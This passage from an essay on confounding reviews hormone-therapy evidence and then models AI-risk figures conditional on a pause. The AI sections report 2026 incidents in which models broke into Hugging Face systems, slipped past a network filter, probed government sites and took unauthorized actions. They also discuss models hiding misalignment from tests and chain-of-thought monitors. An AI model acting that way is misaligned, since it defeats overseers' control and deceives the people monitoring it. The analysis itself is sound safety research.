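| Outcome | Combined therapy: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases | Estrogen alone: hazard ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases |
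|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.18 (0.95–1.45) | 6 | 0.94 (0.78–1.14) | −3 |
| Stroke | 1.37 (1.07–1.76) | 9 | 1.35 (1.07–1.70) | 11 |
| Clot in the lungs | 1.98 (1.36–2.87) | 9 | 1.35 (0.89–2.05) | 4 |
| Clot in a deep vein | 1.87 (1.37–2.54) | 12 | 1.48 (1.06–2.07) | 7 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.24 (1.01–1.53) | 9 | 0.79 (0.61–1.02) | −7 |
| Hip fracture | 0.67 (0.47–0.95) | −6 | 0.67 (0.46–0.96) | −6 |
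| Any fracture | 0.76 (0.69–0.83) | −51 | 0.72 (0.64–0.80) | −61 |
| Death from any cause | 0.97 (0.81–1.16) | −1 | 1.03 (0.88–1.21) | 3 |

In the combined trial, about 35 in 10,000 women on placebo developed coronary heart disease each year. If the pooled ratio of 0.66 had been the effect of the treatment, the rate among women taking hormones would have been about 23 in 10,000, but it was 41.

In the WHI, breast cancer increased only with combined therapy, so it is too simple to say the study showed that hormones cause heart attacks and cancer. Women on estrogen alone had fewer breast cancers, and the reduction was statistically significant after 13 years of follow-up. The women in the two trials differed in several ways, so this is not a randomized comparison of the two treatments. But the placebo groups had similar rates of breast cancer, and Roehm (2015), in *A Reappraisal of Women's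 Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, points out that this makes the progestin the most likely reason for the difference.

The evidence that combined therapy raises the risk of heart disease also weakened. In 2002 the WHI researchers published a hazard ratio of 1.29 (1.02–1.63). With a more complete count of cases, the ratio fell to 1.18 and the interval included no effect. The clearest sign of harm is in the first year, when the ratio was 1.80 (1.08–2.99).

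Manson, Aragaki and Rossouw (2017), in *Menopausal hormone therapy and long-term all-cause and cause-specific mortality*, followed the women for 18 years and found that hormones had no effect on deaths from all causes, from cardiovascular disease or from cancer. *Comparing Cancer Risks and Mortality between Phytopharmaceuticals and Estrogen-Progestogen Medications* quotes their hazard ratio for death, with both trials pooled, as 0.99 (0.94–1.03).

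The 30–50% protection seen in cohort studies was missing in the women the trials enrolled, but the trials don't show that hormones are generally dangerous to the heart. Researchers have proposed three main reasons for the gap between the trials and the cohort studies, each with a different kind of evidence.

### Healthier women

In a cohort study, the women, not the investigators, decide who takes hormones (Ray, 2003). Ray thought much of the discrepancy probably came from the "healthy user" effect. Women who choose a preventive treatment tend to be healthier, have more money and look after themselves in other ways, all of which lower the risk of heart disease whether or not the treatment does anything.

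An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. In a group of 10,000 women, half are prosperous and careful about their health, and the other half are neither. Over some period, 2% of the careful women and 6% of the others develop heart disease. Hormones have no effect on the heart, but 60% of the careful women take them and only 20% of the others do. Among the 4,000 users, 120 develop heart disease, or 3%. Among the 6,000 non-users, 280 do, or 4.7%. The risk ratio is 0.64, so hormones seem to prevent more than a third of heart disease among users, even though they have no effect on it.

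This is healthy-user bias, and it runs in the opposite direction to the bias from treating the sickest. The careful, low-risk women make up 75% of the users but only a third of the non-users. The adjustment formula weights both groups by the real mix of women, which gives a 4% risk with or without hormones.

*Hormone replacement therapy through the lens of epigenetic clock*, a recent observational study, compares death rates among hormone users and other women, adjusting for more of their differences at each step. The unadjusted hazard ratio for death was 0.54. Adjusting for age and race raised it to 0.61, and adding education, income, weight, smoking and drinking raised it to 0.65. Adding diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions left it at 0.65. The adjustments removed some of the apparent benefit, but the hazard ratio remained well below the 0.99 in the WHI trials.

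Some of the remaining gap may be real. Among women in the WHI who started treatment at 50 to 59, the hazard ratio for death during treatment was 0.67 for combined therapy and 0.70 for estrogen alone, though both confidence intervals include 1. The rest is probably residual confounding, as with digoxin, except that here the unrecorded differences favor the treated group.

A woman who has taken hormones for ten years has also kept up a daily treatment, tolerated it, and stayed well enough that no doctor told her to stop. In the WHI estrogen trial, which lasted 7.2 years, the median woman took at least 80% of her pills for only 3.5 years, according to Roehm. Long-term users in a cohort are therefore a select group, even compared with trial volunteers.

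*Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (Buzduga, Bobu and colleagues, 2026) notes that hot flashes, the main reason for taking hormones, are associated with a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Some confounding by indication was therefore probably making hormones look worse. For hormones to look protective anyway, the users' healthier habits would have had to outweigh this effect.

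### Women already on the drug

The second explanation is that the two kinds of study started counting outcomes at different points. Time zero is the moment from which a study counts the outcomes of both groups. In a trial, it is the day of random assignment, so every heart attack after the first dose counts. Many cohort studies instead enrolled women who were already taking hormones, some for years, and counted from enrollment, so they missed any harm that came soon after the first dose.

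Suppose 10,000 women start hormones and 10,000 similar women do not. In each group 1,000 women have badly diseased arteries, and only they have heart attacks, at a rate of 10% a year. Hormones triple that rate in the first year and have no effect on it afterwards.

| | Heart attacks on hormones | Heart attacks without hormones | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 3.0 |
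| Second year, among women who have had no heart attack | 70 of 9,700 | 90 of 9,900 | 0.79 |
| Both years, counted from the first dose | 370 of 10,000 | 190 of 10,000 | 1.95 |

A researcher who enrolls women at the end of the first year gets the middle row and wrongly concludes that hormones prevent a fifth of heart attacks, when they prevented none. The researcher has missed the 200 extra heart attacks of the first year. Those heart attacks also removed many of the most vulnerable women from the hormone group, leaving it healthier than the comparison group. Her, Rouette and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, call this second problem the depletion of susceptibles. It occurs even when the two groups start out identical, so adjusting for wealth or smoking does not remove it.

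The real pattern looks similar, though less extreme. HERS, an earlier randomized trial, gave combined therapy or a placebo to women who already had coronary disease. Over the whole trial, hormones made no difference to coronary events, with a hazard ratio of 0.99, but the ratio was 1.52 in the first year and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. Buzduga and colleagues warn against reading the later figure as a delayed benefit, because the women who remain after several years are no longer the randomized groups. The later figure is also very close to the 0.66 from the pooled cohort studies. The match must be partly coincidence, since most women in the cohorts had no heart disease, but a cohort study that recruited long-standing users would have measured risk only in this later period.

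According to *Point*, a commentary on how epidemiologists should study long-standing users, the late start explains why cohorts and trials seemed to contradict each other. Its main evidence comes from the WHI, which also followed a cohort of women outside the trials. In *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, Prentice, Langer and colleagues sorted that cohort's hormone users by how long they had been taking hormones, and its results for heart disease were then consistent with the trial's.

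Starting follow-up after treatment has begun can also make a treatment look more harmful. In the combined trial, women assigned to hormones who had never used them before had fewer breast cancers than the placebo group over the first three years (a hazard ratio of 0.71) and slightly more over six (1.10). Zahl and Mæhlen (2015), in *Bias in Observational Studies*, think the most likely reason is that hormones make breast tissue denser, which hides small tumors on mammograms until they grow. They reanalyzed the trial's data as a cohort study would, starting with women already one to five years into treatment and following them for three more. The ratio rose from 1.10 to 1.27. It rose to 1.48 when they assumed that a tenth of the non-users started hormones each year, because new users have unusually few diagnoses and so make the comparison group look healthier. Allowing for errors in how women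 report past use brought it to 1.68.

The same kind of late start to observation therefore made combined therapy look better for the heart than it was and worse for the breast. The direction of the error depends on whether risk was higher or lower in the early period the study misses than in the later one.

### Making a cohort imitate a trial

The third explanation is that the women were different ages. Palacios, who has consulted for or received funding from several drug companies, puts the average age at starting hormones at 52 in the observational studies and 63 in the WHI. The average time since menopause was 1.5 years in the observational studies and 12 years in the WHI. If hormones affect older arteries differently, the results of both kinds of study could be correct for the women they included.

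Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, tested the second and third explanations together. They reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study as a sequence of small trials, each with its own time zero. In each trial, they divided the women eligible to start combined therapy into those who started and those who didn't, then counted cases of heart disease in both groups from that point on. A woman who didn't start could be in the comparison group for one trial and start hormones in a later one. Like the WHI researchers, they used an intention-to-treat analysis as their main analysis, which kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started hormones. This preserves the comparison made at time zero but blurs the effect of actually taking the treatment.

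| Nurses' Health Study, starters against non-starters | Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 | 0.92–2.20 |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78–1.18 |
| Started within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 | 0.61–1.14 |
| Started later | 1.12 | 0.84–1.48 |

The same nurses' records that had supported heart protection now showed an early rise in risk and no clear effect overall. The pattern by years since menopause also resembles the WHI's. Palacios quotes an earlier analysis of the combined trial, in which the risk ratio was 0.89 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.22 for those ten to nineteen years past it, and 1.71 for those twenty or more years past it. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the nurses' results disagreed with the trial's.

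They also estimated the effect of staying on the treatment, giving extra weight to women who kept to their original choice to represent similar women who hadn't. The ratio for the first two years rose to 1.61, and the ratio for women who started within ten years of menopause fell to 0.54. The interval for the second ratio is 0.19 to 1.51, which is compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm.

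When counting began with their first dose, the nurses who started hormones did not look well protected over the whole follow-up, as they should have if healthy-user bias fully explained the apparent benefit. This evidence is not conclusive. All of the women were registered nurses, so users and non-users probably differed less in education and income than they would in the general population. The overall ratio of 0.96 is also about a fifth lower than the trial's 1.18, so some healthy-user bias may remain, although chance or the nurses' younger age could also account for the difference.

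On balance, hormone therapy looked protective mainly because of healthy-user bias and timing, which includes both the late start of counting and the age at which women began treatment. How much each contributed is uncertain and probably varies by study. Timing seems to have mattered more among the nurses, while the death rates in less uniform groups of women are hard to explain without healthy-user bias.

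Similar gaps persist in newer research. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. In the observational studies, hormone users had 21% fewer heart attacks, a reduction the trials did not confirm. Both kinds of study linked hormones to blood clots in the veins, with a risk ratio of 1.32 in the observational studies and 1.70 in the trials. One would expect the observational figures to be lower for both outcomes if the users were healthier to begin with or had already survived the riskiest period. The women in the trials were also older and had more illnesses, which may account for some of the gap.

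### The timing hypothesis

The difference in age may also reflect a real effect of the drug. According to the timing hypothesis, estrogen benefits healthy arteries and harms diseased ones, so it helps women who start soon after menopause and harms those who start late. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* (Hodis, 2008) puts the dividing line at about age 60, or ten years after menopause. If that is right, the old cohort studies were partly correct about the women who usually take hormones, and the WHI tested a different group.

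The best support comes from the estrogen-alone trial. Its hazard ratios for coronary heart disease were 0.60 for women in their fifties, 0.95 for those in their sixties and 1.09 for those in their seventies. After 13 years, the ratio for the youngest group was 0.65, with a confidence interval (0.44–0.96) that excludes no effect. Roehm calculates that one fewer woman had a heart attack for every 76 who started estrogen in their fifties. He argues that these women benefited overall, a conclusion the WHI researchers did not draw.

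This is based on small numbers, however. During treatment, 21 women in their fifties developed coronary heart disease on estrogen and 35 on placebo. Roehm's figure of 76 has an interval from about 40 to 497. Manson and colleagues ran many subgroup comparisons without correcting for their number, and they advise readers to interpret the results cautiously. Roehm accepts that a subgroup analysis is not enough to justify prevention guidelines.

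Combined therapy did not show the pattern by age, with ratios of 1.34, 1.01 and 1.31 for the three age groups. Grouping the women by years since menopause gives something closer to the predicted trend, but it was not statistically significant in the final analysis.

Later trials have not resolved the dispute. In a Danish trial of recently menopausal women, those given hormones had about half the combined rate of death, heart attack and heart failure of those left untreated (hazard ratio 0.48, confidence interval 0.26 to 0.87). But the trial was fairly small, and the women knew whether they were taking hormones. ELITE, which randomized women to estradiol (a form of estrogen) or a placebo, found that treatment slowed thickening of the neck arteries only in women who had recently gone through menopause. It measured artery walls, not heart attacks, and coronary scans showed no significant difference.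 Cagnacci and Venier count a third trial, KEEPS, as evidence of protection in younger women, but Roehm, who also favors early treatment, reports that it found no significant difference in artery thickness or coronary calcium.

Buzduga and colleagues also describe a Swedish study that used national records of 919,614 women aged 50 to 58 to imitate a trial. The timing hypothesis predicts a benefit at these ages, but oral combined therapy was associated with more ischemic heart disease (hazard ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.46) and more clots (1.61). Estrogen delivered through the skin had a better safety record. Because the study is observational, healthy-user bias could still have affected it, but that bias would make hormones look safer than they are.

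The Nurses' Health Study also agrees better with the WHI once the ages match. *Hormone therapy use and risk of chronic disease* reports close agreement between the two on most outcomes for women who started therapy at 50 to 59. The exception was heart attack among women on combined therapy, the outcome for which the WHI gives the timing hypothesis the weakest support.

Starting estrogen-only therapy early could plausibly help, but this is far from proven. The evidence suggests that combined pills give little or no protection at any age.

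### The boxed warning

After 2002, the FDA put a boxed warning, its most serious kind, on all estrogen drugs. Buzduga and colleagues report that hormone use among postmenopausal American women fell from 26.9% in 1999 to 4.7% in 2020.

On November 10, 2025, the US health department announced that the FDA was starting to remove the boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone-based menopause drugs. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that the change covers more than 20 pills, patches and creams, and that some doctors thought the process behind the decision was flawed. Estrogen-alone products that act on the whole body will keep their warning about cancer of the uterine lining. The new labels will recommend starting whole-body treatments before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The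 FDA has since approved the first six revised labels, and 29 companies have submitted changes.

The old warning was flawed because it applied findings from women with an average age of 63, who took one particular set of drugs, to younger women and to different products. JoAnn Manson, one of the WHI investigators, told reporters that without the warning, people may pay more attention to how the results differ by age and underlying health.

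Some of the official reasons for the change go beyond the evidence, though. HHS described the WHI's increase in breast cancer as statistically non-significant. In the fuller data for combined therapy, the increase was significant during treatment and clearer after 13 years, with 434 cases in the hormone group and 323 in the placebo group. HHS also said that women who start early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50%. That figure matches the top of the range from the old cohort studies and has some support from the small Danish trial, but the WHI results for combined therapy don't support it at any age.

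Medical societies accept hormone therapy for symptoms such as hot flashes, but they still do not recommend it for preventing heart disease.

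## How alarm brings on a pause and raises the figure

Doctors reserved digoxin for patients who were getting worse, which made the drug look deadly. Similarly, AI companies have so far paused when something had gone wrong or a test suggested that it soon could. If governments behave the same way, pauses will be more common in dangerous worlds, and the risk figure conditional on a pause will be higher than the risk if a pause were imposed. The size of this gap depends on how closely alarm (public or internal evidence of danger) follows the real danger.

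### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. The first pause followed a break-in in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. A second alarm came in early August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has such abilities if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

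OpenAI gives both events as reasons for slowing down. It stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment, and many Astra jobs had to wait until they met stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) names the same two triggers, but adds that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had persuaded the company by September 1 that Astra did meet the critical threshold.

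The second pause came three weeks later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an incident on September 20, when an agent in training that should have seen only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) connects the timing to OpenAI's disclosure, hours before it announced the pause, that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. Whichever mattered more, the company had bad news before it paused. Training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

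In mid-August, Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, it disclosed that it had paused some work after its own models took unauthorized actions. It had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and shut down riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anyone sorting companies into "paused" and "not paused" from their public statements in August would have put Anthropic in the wrong group.

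These cases support the claim that alarm brings on pauses, but there are few of them and they are not independent. Anthropic found evidence of its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face. The pauses were also short, and neither company stopped development altogether. The cases are better evidence about what makes a company pause than about what would make a government act.

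### Rules that tie a pause to bad news

Some company policies explicitly tie pauses to alarm. Once a model reaches a critical threshold, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy behind the Astra decision, requires extra safeguards during development as well as at release, and work without them has to wait. OpenAI has also had a faster rule since August. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

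Pauses under the two rules would carry very different amounts of information. Harmless events will set off many 30-minute alerts, so news of a brief stop in training isn't very worrying. A company that delays its most valuable model for weeks has probably seen something worse. A pause can even reveal danger that outsiders don't otherwise know about. After the Hugging Face incident, a technology executive told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

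Proposals for future rules have the same structure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, recommends that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A strict version of that rule would stop development wherever a developer could not argue convincingly that it was safe, which would happen more often where alignment was harder. The rule is sensible, as is giving a drug to the patients who need it, but it would make a raw comparison of paused and unpaused projects misleading.

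In *AI 2040*, the scenario behind Kokotajlo's 15%, alarm also comes before the international deal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by one of the scenario's contributors, the president proposes joint regulation to China only after several "Mythos moments" (presumably a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models) convince the US government that events are getting out of control. The post presents the plan as something to have ready for a crisis, so the plan's supporters expect the world to adopt it, if at all, after a serious scare.

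*AI 2040* combines these shocks with unusually wise American leadership, which it assumes for the sake of the story. A forecaster who pictures that world therefore has to allow for both the shocks and the good judgment, which affect the risk in opposite directions.

### Calls without an incident, and alarm without a pause

People often call for a pause when nothing in particular has gone wrong. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories were worried about the pace of the race between labs and about what later systems might do, but they weren't responding to an accident. The labs kept training. *AI 2040* is another example, since the AI Futures Project had spent most of a year on it before it came out in July.

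Alarm doesn't always lead to a pause either. In September, the same week OpenAI halted its training, President Trump met Xi Jinping and agreed to share information about AI dangers. Condon reports that Trump afterwards told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Unlike the companies, which were alarmed enough to stop some work, Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown.

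Calls for a pause that weren't prompted by an incident don't weaken the case for confounding much, because the risk figure conditional on a pause depends on what causes pauses, not on what causes calls for them. But they do show that a pause could come from something other than alarm, such as a political movement or anger over lost jobs. A realistic model should therefore give safe worlds some chance of pausing and dangerous worlds a fair chance of not pausing.

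### A model in which alarm follows danger

Suppose alignment is hard in 40% of worlds and easy in the rest. Governments impose a pause in 50% of the hard worlds, where alarms are frequent, and in 10% of the easy ones. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 50% in a hard world and 5% in an easy one. A pause cuts both risks by two fifths, to 30% and 3%. The table applies these invented numbers to 10,000 worlds.

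| | Worlds that pause | Catastrophes among them | Worlds that don't | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) |
| Alignment is easy | 600 | 18 (3%) | 5,400 | 270 (5%) |
| All worlds | 2,600 | 618 (23.8%) | 7,400 | 1,270 (17.2%) |

Catastrophe is more likely with a pause (23.8%) than without one (17.2%), even though a pause lowers the risk in every world. Hard worlds make up 77% of the worlds with a pause and 27% of those without one, so the bottom row mostly compares hard worlds with easy ones.

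The adjustment formula weights each kind of world by its actual share. If governments paused everywhere, the risk would be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 3%, or 13.8%. If they paused nowhere, it would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. A president who compared the unadjusted figures, 23.8% with a pause and 17.2% without, and decided against a pause would be choosing a 23% risk over a 13.8% one.

The 23.8% is still the right figure for someone who knows only that there is a pause. Before the news, the risk was about 19%, the average over all 10,000 worlds. The news raises it to about 24% because a pause suggests that alignment is probably hard, which adds more risk than the pause will remove.

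The result depends on how selective the trigger is. If governments were so cautious that 40% of easy worlds paused as well, the risk given a pause would fall to 15.3% and the risk given no pause would rise to 21.1%. The pause would then look helpful, though less helpful than it is.

### When danger hides

The model above assumes that hard worlds look hard, but Kokotajlo doubts that they always will. In the 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he describes "hidden failures" that only become obvious when it is too late to fix them. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might realize that it was misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needed to. Developers who tested such a system would get reassuring results, and nobody would have much reason to pause.

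We can include this possibility by splitting the hard worlds in half. In the visibly hard worlds, incidents and failed tests show that something is wrong, while in the silently hard ones the systems seem fine.

| | Share of worlds | Chance of a pause | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 60% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Visibly hard | 20% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
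| Silently hard | 20% | 10% | 60% | 36% |

In this model, silently hard worlds have a higher risk because people can respond to problems they can see, with or without a pause. For example, Axios reported that after its incidents in 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. That work would have made its systems safer even if training had never stopped.

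The average risk in the hard worlds hasn't changed, so neither have the interventional figures. The risk is 23% if governments pause nowhere and 13.8% if they pause everywhere. The evidential figures change considerably. Of 10,000 worlds, 2,000 now pause, and 378 of those (18.9%) end in catastrophe. Of the 8,000 that don't pause, 1,670 (20.9%) end in catastrophe. A pause still removes two fifths of the risk, but comparing the worlds that pause with those that don't makes the reduction look like only a tenth.

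The misleading comparison is closer to the truth because the group of worlds without a pause now contains most of the silently hard worlds, where people didn't realize they were in trouble. Those worlds account for 1,080 of the group's 1,670 catastrophes, which makes the group look more dangerous than before.

If hidden danger is much worse than visible danger, the error can reverse. Suppose the unpaused risk is 20% in visibly hard worlds and 80% in silently hard ones, with everything else the same. The interventional figures are still 23% and 13.8%, but the risk given a pause is now 12.9% and the risk given none is 23.4%, so a pause looks slightly better than it is. In this model, alarm raises the pause-conditional figure only if the worlds where the alarm sounds are more dangerous than the average world, not just more dangerous than the easy ones.

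### Why symptoms may be less reliable in AI

Medicine has silent diseases too. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but a doctor can find it with a cuff. Unlike an artery, an AI system might be able to tell that it is being measured. One of OpenAI's main ways to check its models is to read the reasoning they write down as they work. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work by Anthropic scientists, has found that this written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motivations.

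Training away a warning sign can also make the underlying problem harder to detect. If developers train a model whenever its written reasoning looks bad, the model may develop better goals, or it may only learn to write more acceptable reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company knew about this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. If that precaution fails, there will be fewer alarms even though the danger is the same.

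The number of alarms also depends on how hard people look. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI didn't monitor all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. It has since extended its monitoring. A company that monitors more closely will report more incidents than an equally dangerous competitor that doesn't check. Hormone therapy probably misled researchers in a similar way by hiding small tumors on mammograms.

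Some alarms may instead overstate the danger. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests where it had deliberately removed its models' normal safeguards against hacking, and in one case a misconfigured test environment gave a model internet access. An incident like that could reflect bad goals, careless engineering or both. The Astra result was accurate, but it measured the model's hacking ability, and a very capable model might still be easy to align.

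Doctors learned which symptoms matter by following many patients until they recovered or died. Nobody has watched an AI catastrophe develop, so nobody knows which warning signs come before one. Forecasters who believe that alarms follow danger closely should expect the pause-conditional figure to be well above the interventional one. Those more worried about deception should expect a smaller gap, or even a gap in the other direction.

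### The case that pauses do harm

A high estimate of the risk of catastrophe given a pause could reflect confounding, but a pause might also make catastrophe more likely. Similarly, the aggressive treatment of intensive-care patients in the 1990s seems to have killed some of them. People who worry about this usually have one of three mechanisms in mind.

The first is a compute overhang. Chip factories keep producing during a pause on training, so if the pause collapses, developers can race with much more computing power than they had before. In the interview, Kokotajlo estimated that a broken deal could leave them with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, and progress would be correspondingly faster.

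Plan A calls for destroying the hardware built since the deal, which would remove much of the overhang if the governments went through with it. But they would have to do so just as they stopped trusting each other, and while one or both might be hiding chips. They also couldn't destroy what researchers had learned in the meantime about training AI more efficiently.

The more likely a pause is to collapse, the more the overhang matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 23% without a pause, 10% with a pause that holds and 40% with one that collapses. A pause then reduces the risk on average as long as the chance of collapse is below 43%, because (23 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.43. Arms control agreements give some idea of how long a pause might last. Astral Codex Ten mentions the START treaties between the US and Russia, which held for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the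 Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. This is why the scenario's authors want to finish the work within a decade or two.

The second mechanism is that if only cautious developers pause, reckless ones will build a larger share of the most advanced systems. In *AI 2040*, the US government holds back for this reason until it can negotiate with China, and a version of the same argument lies behind Trump's remark about brakes. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the US also slows China. That is a good argument for a short pause by a country with a clear lead, but it gets weaker the longer the pause lasts, because a competitor that has caught up no longer relies on the leader's progress.

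A verified agreement between the two countries avoids much of this problem because both stop at once. By the scenario's estimates, inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. If those estimates are right, the argument about rivals applies mainly to pauses by one company or one country. The 2026 pauses were of this kind, but they were probably too short to change who was ahead.

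The third mechanism is coercion. Today, the most advanced systems need enormous data centers, which are easy to find. As chips and algorithms improve, a small laboratory may be able to train something equally dangerous. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that governments might then have to stop it with what look like authoritarian methods, or hold back economic growth overall. A government with the power to inspect every computer could abuse that power, and if "total catastrophe" includes a permanent dictatorship, enforcing a pause could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The usual reply is to end the pause before enforcement has to go that far, which helps only if researchers solve alignment by then.

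Apart from any problems with enforcement, a long delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The blog post's author isn't very worried about these dangers over five years but thinks they would eventually outweigh the benefits of waiting, probably after some decades.

### Three explanations of the same figures

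These arguments make it plausible that some pauses would do harm, especially long ones by a single country, but they don't show whether harm explains any particular high figure. The table gives three sets of assumptions that produce almost identical risk figures conditional on a pause. In all three, alignment is hard in 40% of worlds.

| | A pause helps | A pause does nothing | A pause does harm |
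|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause: hard / easy worlds | 50% / 10% | 35% / 20% | 26% / 26% |
| Risk in hard worlds: without / with a pause | 50% / 30% | 40% / 40% | 37% / 52% |
| Risk in easy worlds: without / with a pause | 5% / 3% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 5% |
| Risk given that a pause happens | 23.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Risk given that none happens | 17.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Risk if governments paused everywhere | 13.8% | 19.0% | 23.8% |
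| Risk if governments paused nowhere | 23.0% | 19.0% | 17.2% |

A forecaster who gave only the two conditional figures, 23.8% and about 17.2%, could believe any of the three. Refusing to pause adds about nine percentage points of risk in the first column and removes almost seven in the third. The two hospitals with identical death counts posed the same problem.

Evidence about the other rows would help, but more precise figures wouldn't. In 2026, companies paused after alarms, which bears on the first row. This evidence counts against the third column's assumption that pauses are equally likely in every world, at least if governments would act for similar reasons and the alarms reflected real danger. The more closely pauses follow danger, the less harm pausing can do if the two figures stay the same. Hidden danger weakens this inference, because pauses that follow visible trouble may still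 not happen in the worst worlds.

Evidence about what a pause does would bear on the second and third rows. Before anyone pauses, researchers can study how fast the stock of chips grows, how quickly competitors catch up and how well inspectors can find hidden data centers. The tabletop games in which the organizers imposed a deal are a first attempt to combine the answers.

In the published forecasts, though, the risk is several times lower with a slowdown than without one. If alarm were the only important difference between worlds that pause and worlds that don't, these forecasts would probably understate how much a slowdown helps. But two governments that can agree on a ten-year slowdown and keep to it may also be better than most at handling AI in other ways.

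## How capable governments and survival lower the figure

Governments that could negotiate and police a ten-year slowdown might enforce higher safety standards even without one, or react faster when something went wrong. The worlds that reach a deal may therefore be safer for reasons unrelated to the deal, much as the women who took hormones were often healthier before they started taking them.

A second error lowers the figure further. A world can pause only if it has survived until the pause begins, so worlds that pause have already got through some of the danger.

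### A pause that does nothing

Suppose 30% of worlds have capable institutions, meaning competent governments, workable relations between the major powers and careful companies. A pause happens in half of these worlds and in 5% of the others. The chance of catastrophe is 10% in capable worlds and 30% in the others, whether or not there is a pause.

| | Worlds that pause | Catastrophes among them | Worlds that don't | Catastrophes among them |
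|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 1,500 | 150 (10%) |
| Less capable | 350 | 105 (30%) | 6,650 | 1,995 (30%) |
| All worlds | 1,850 | 255 (13.8%) | 8,150 | 2,145 (26.3%) |

In this example, catastrophe is about half as likely in worlds that pause as in worlds that don't, even though pausing has no effect on the risk. The difference arises because worlds with capable governments make up 81% of those that pause and 18% of those that don't. The adjustment formula gives a 24% risk whether governments pause everywhere or nowhere. A less capable government that paused in the hope of lowering its risk to 13.8%, the figure for worlds that pause, would still face a 30% risk.

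Competence may also change how much good a pause does. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly in favor of being able to restrain AI, warns that a badly executed attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Suppose a pause halves the risk in capable worlds and does nothing in the others. The risk given a pause then falls to 9.7%, almost 17 points below the 26.3% risk without one. But pausing everywhere would lower the average risk by only 1.5 points, from 24% to 22.5%, because a pause would do nothing in most worlds.

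### Which governments restrain themselves

Countries choose which treaties to sign, so political scientists who study treaties have the same problem as epidemiologists who study drugs. Von Stein makes this comparison with medicine in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of their yearly records, and other countries had them in 76% of theirs.

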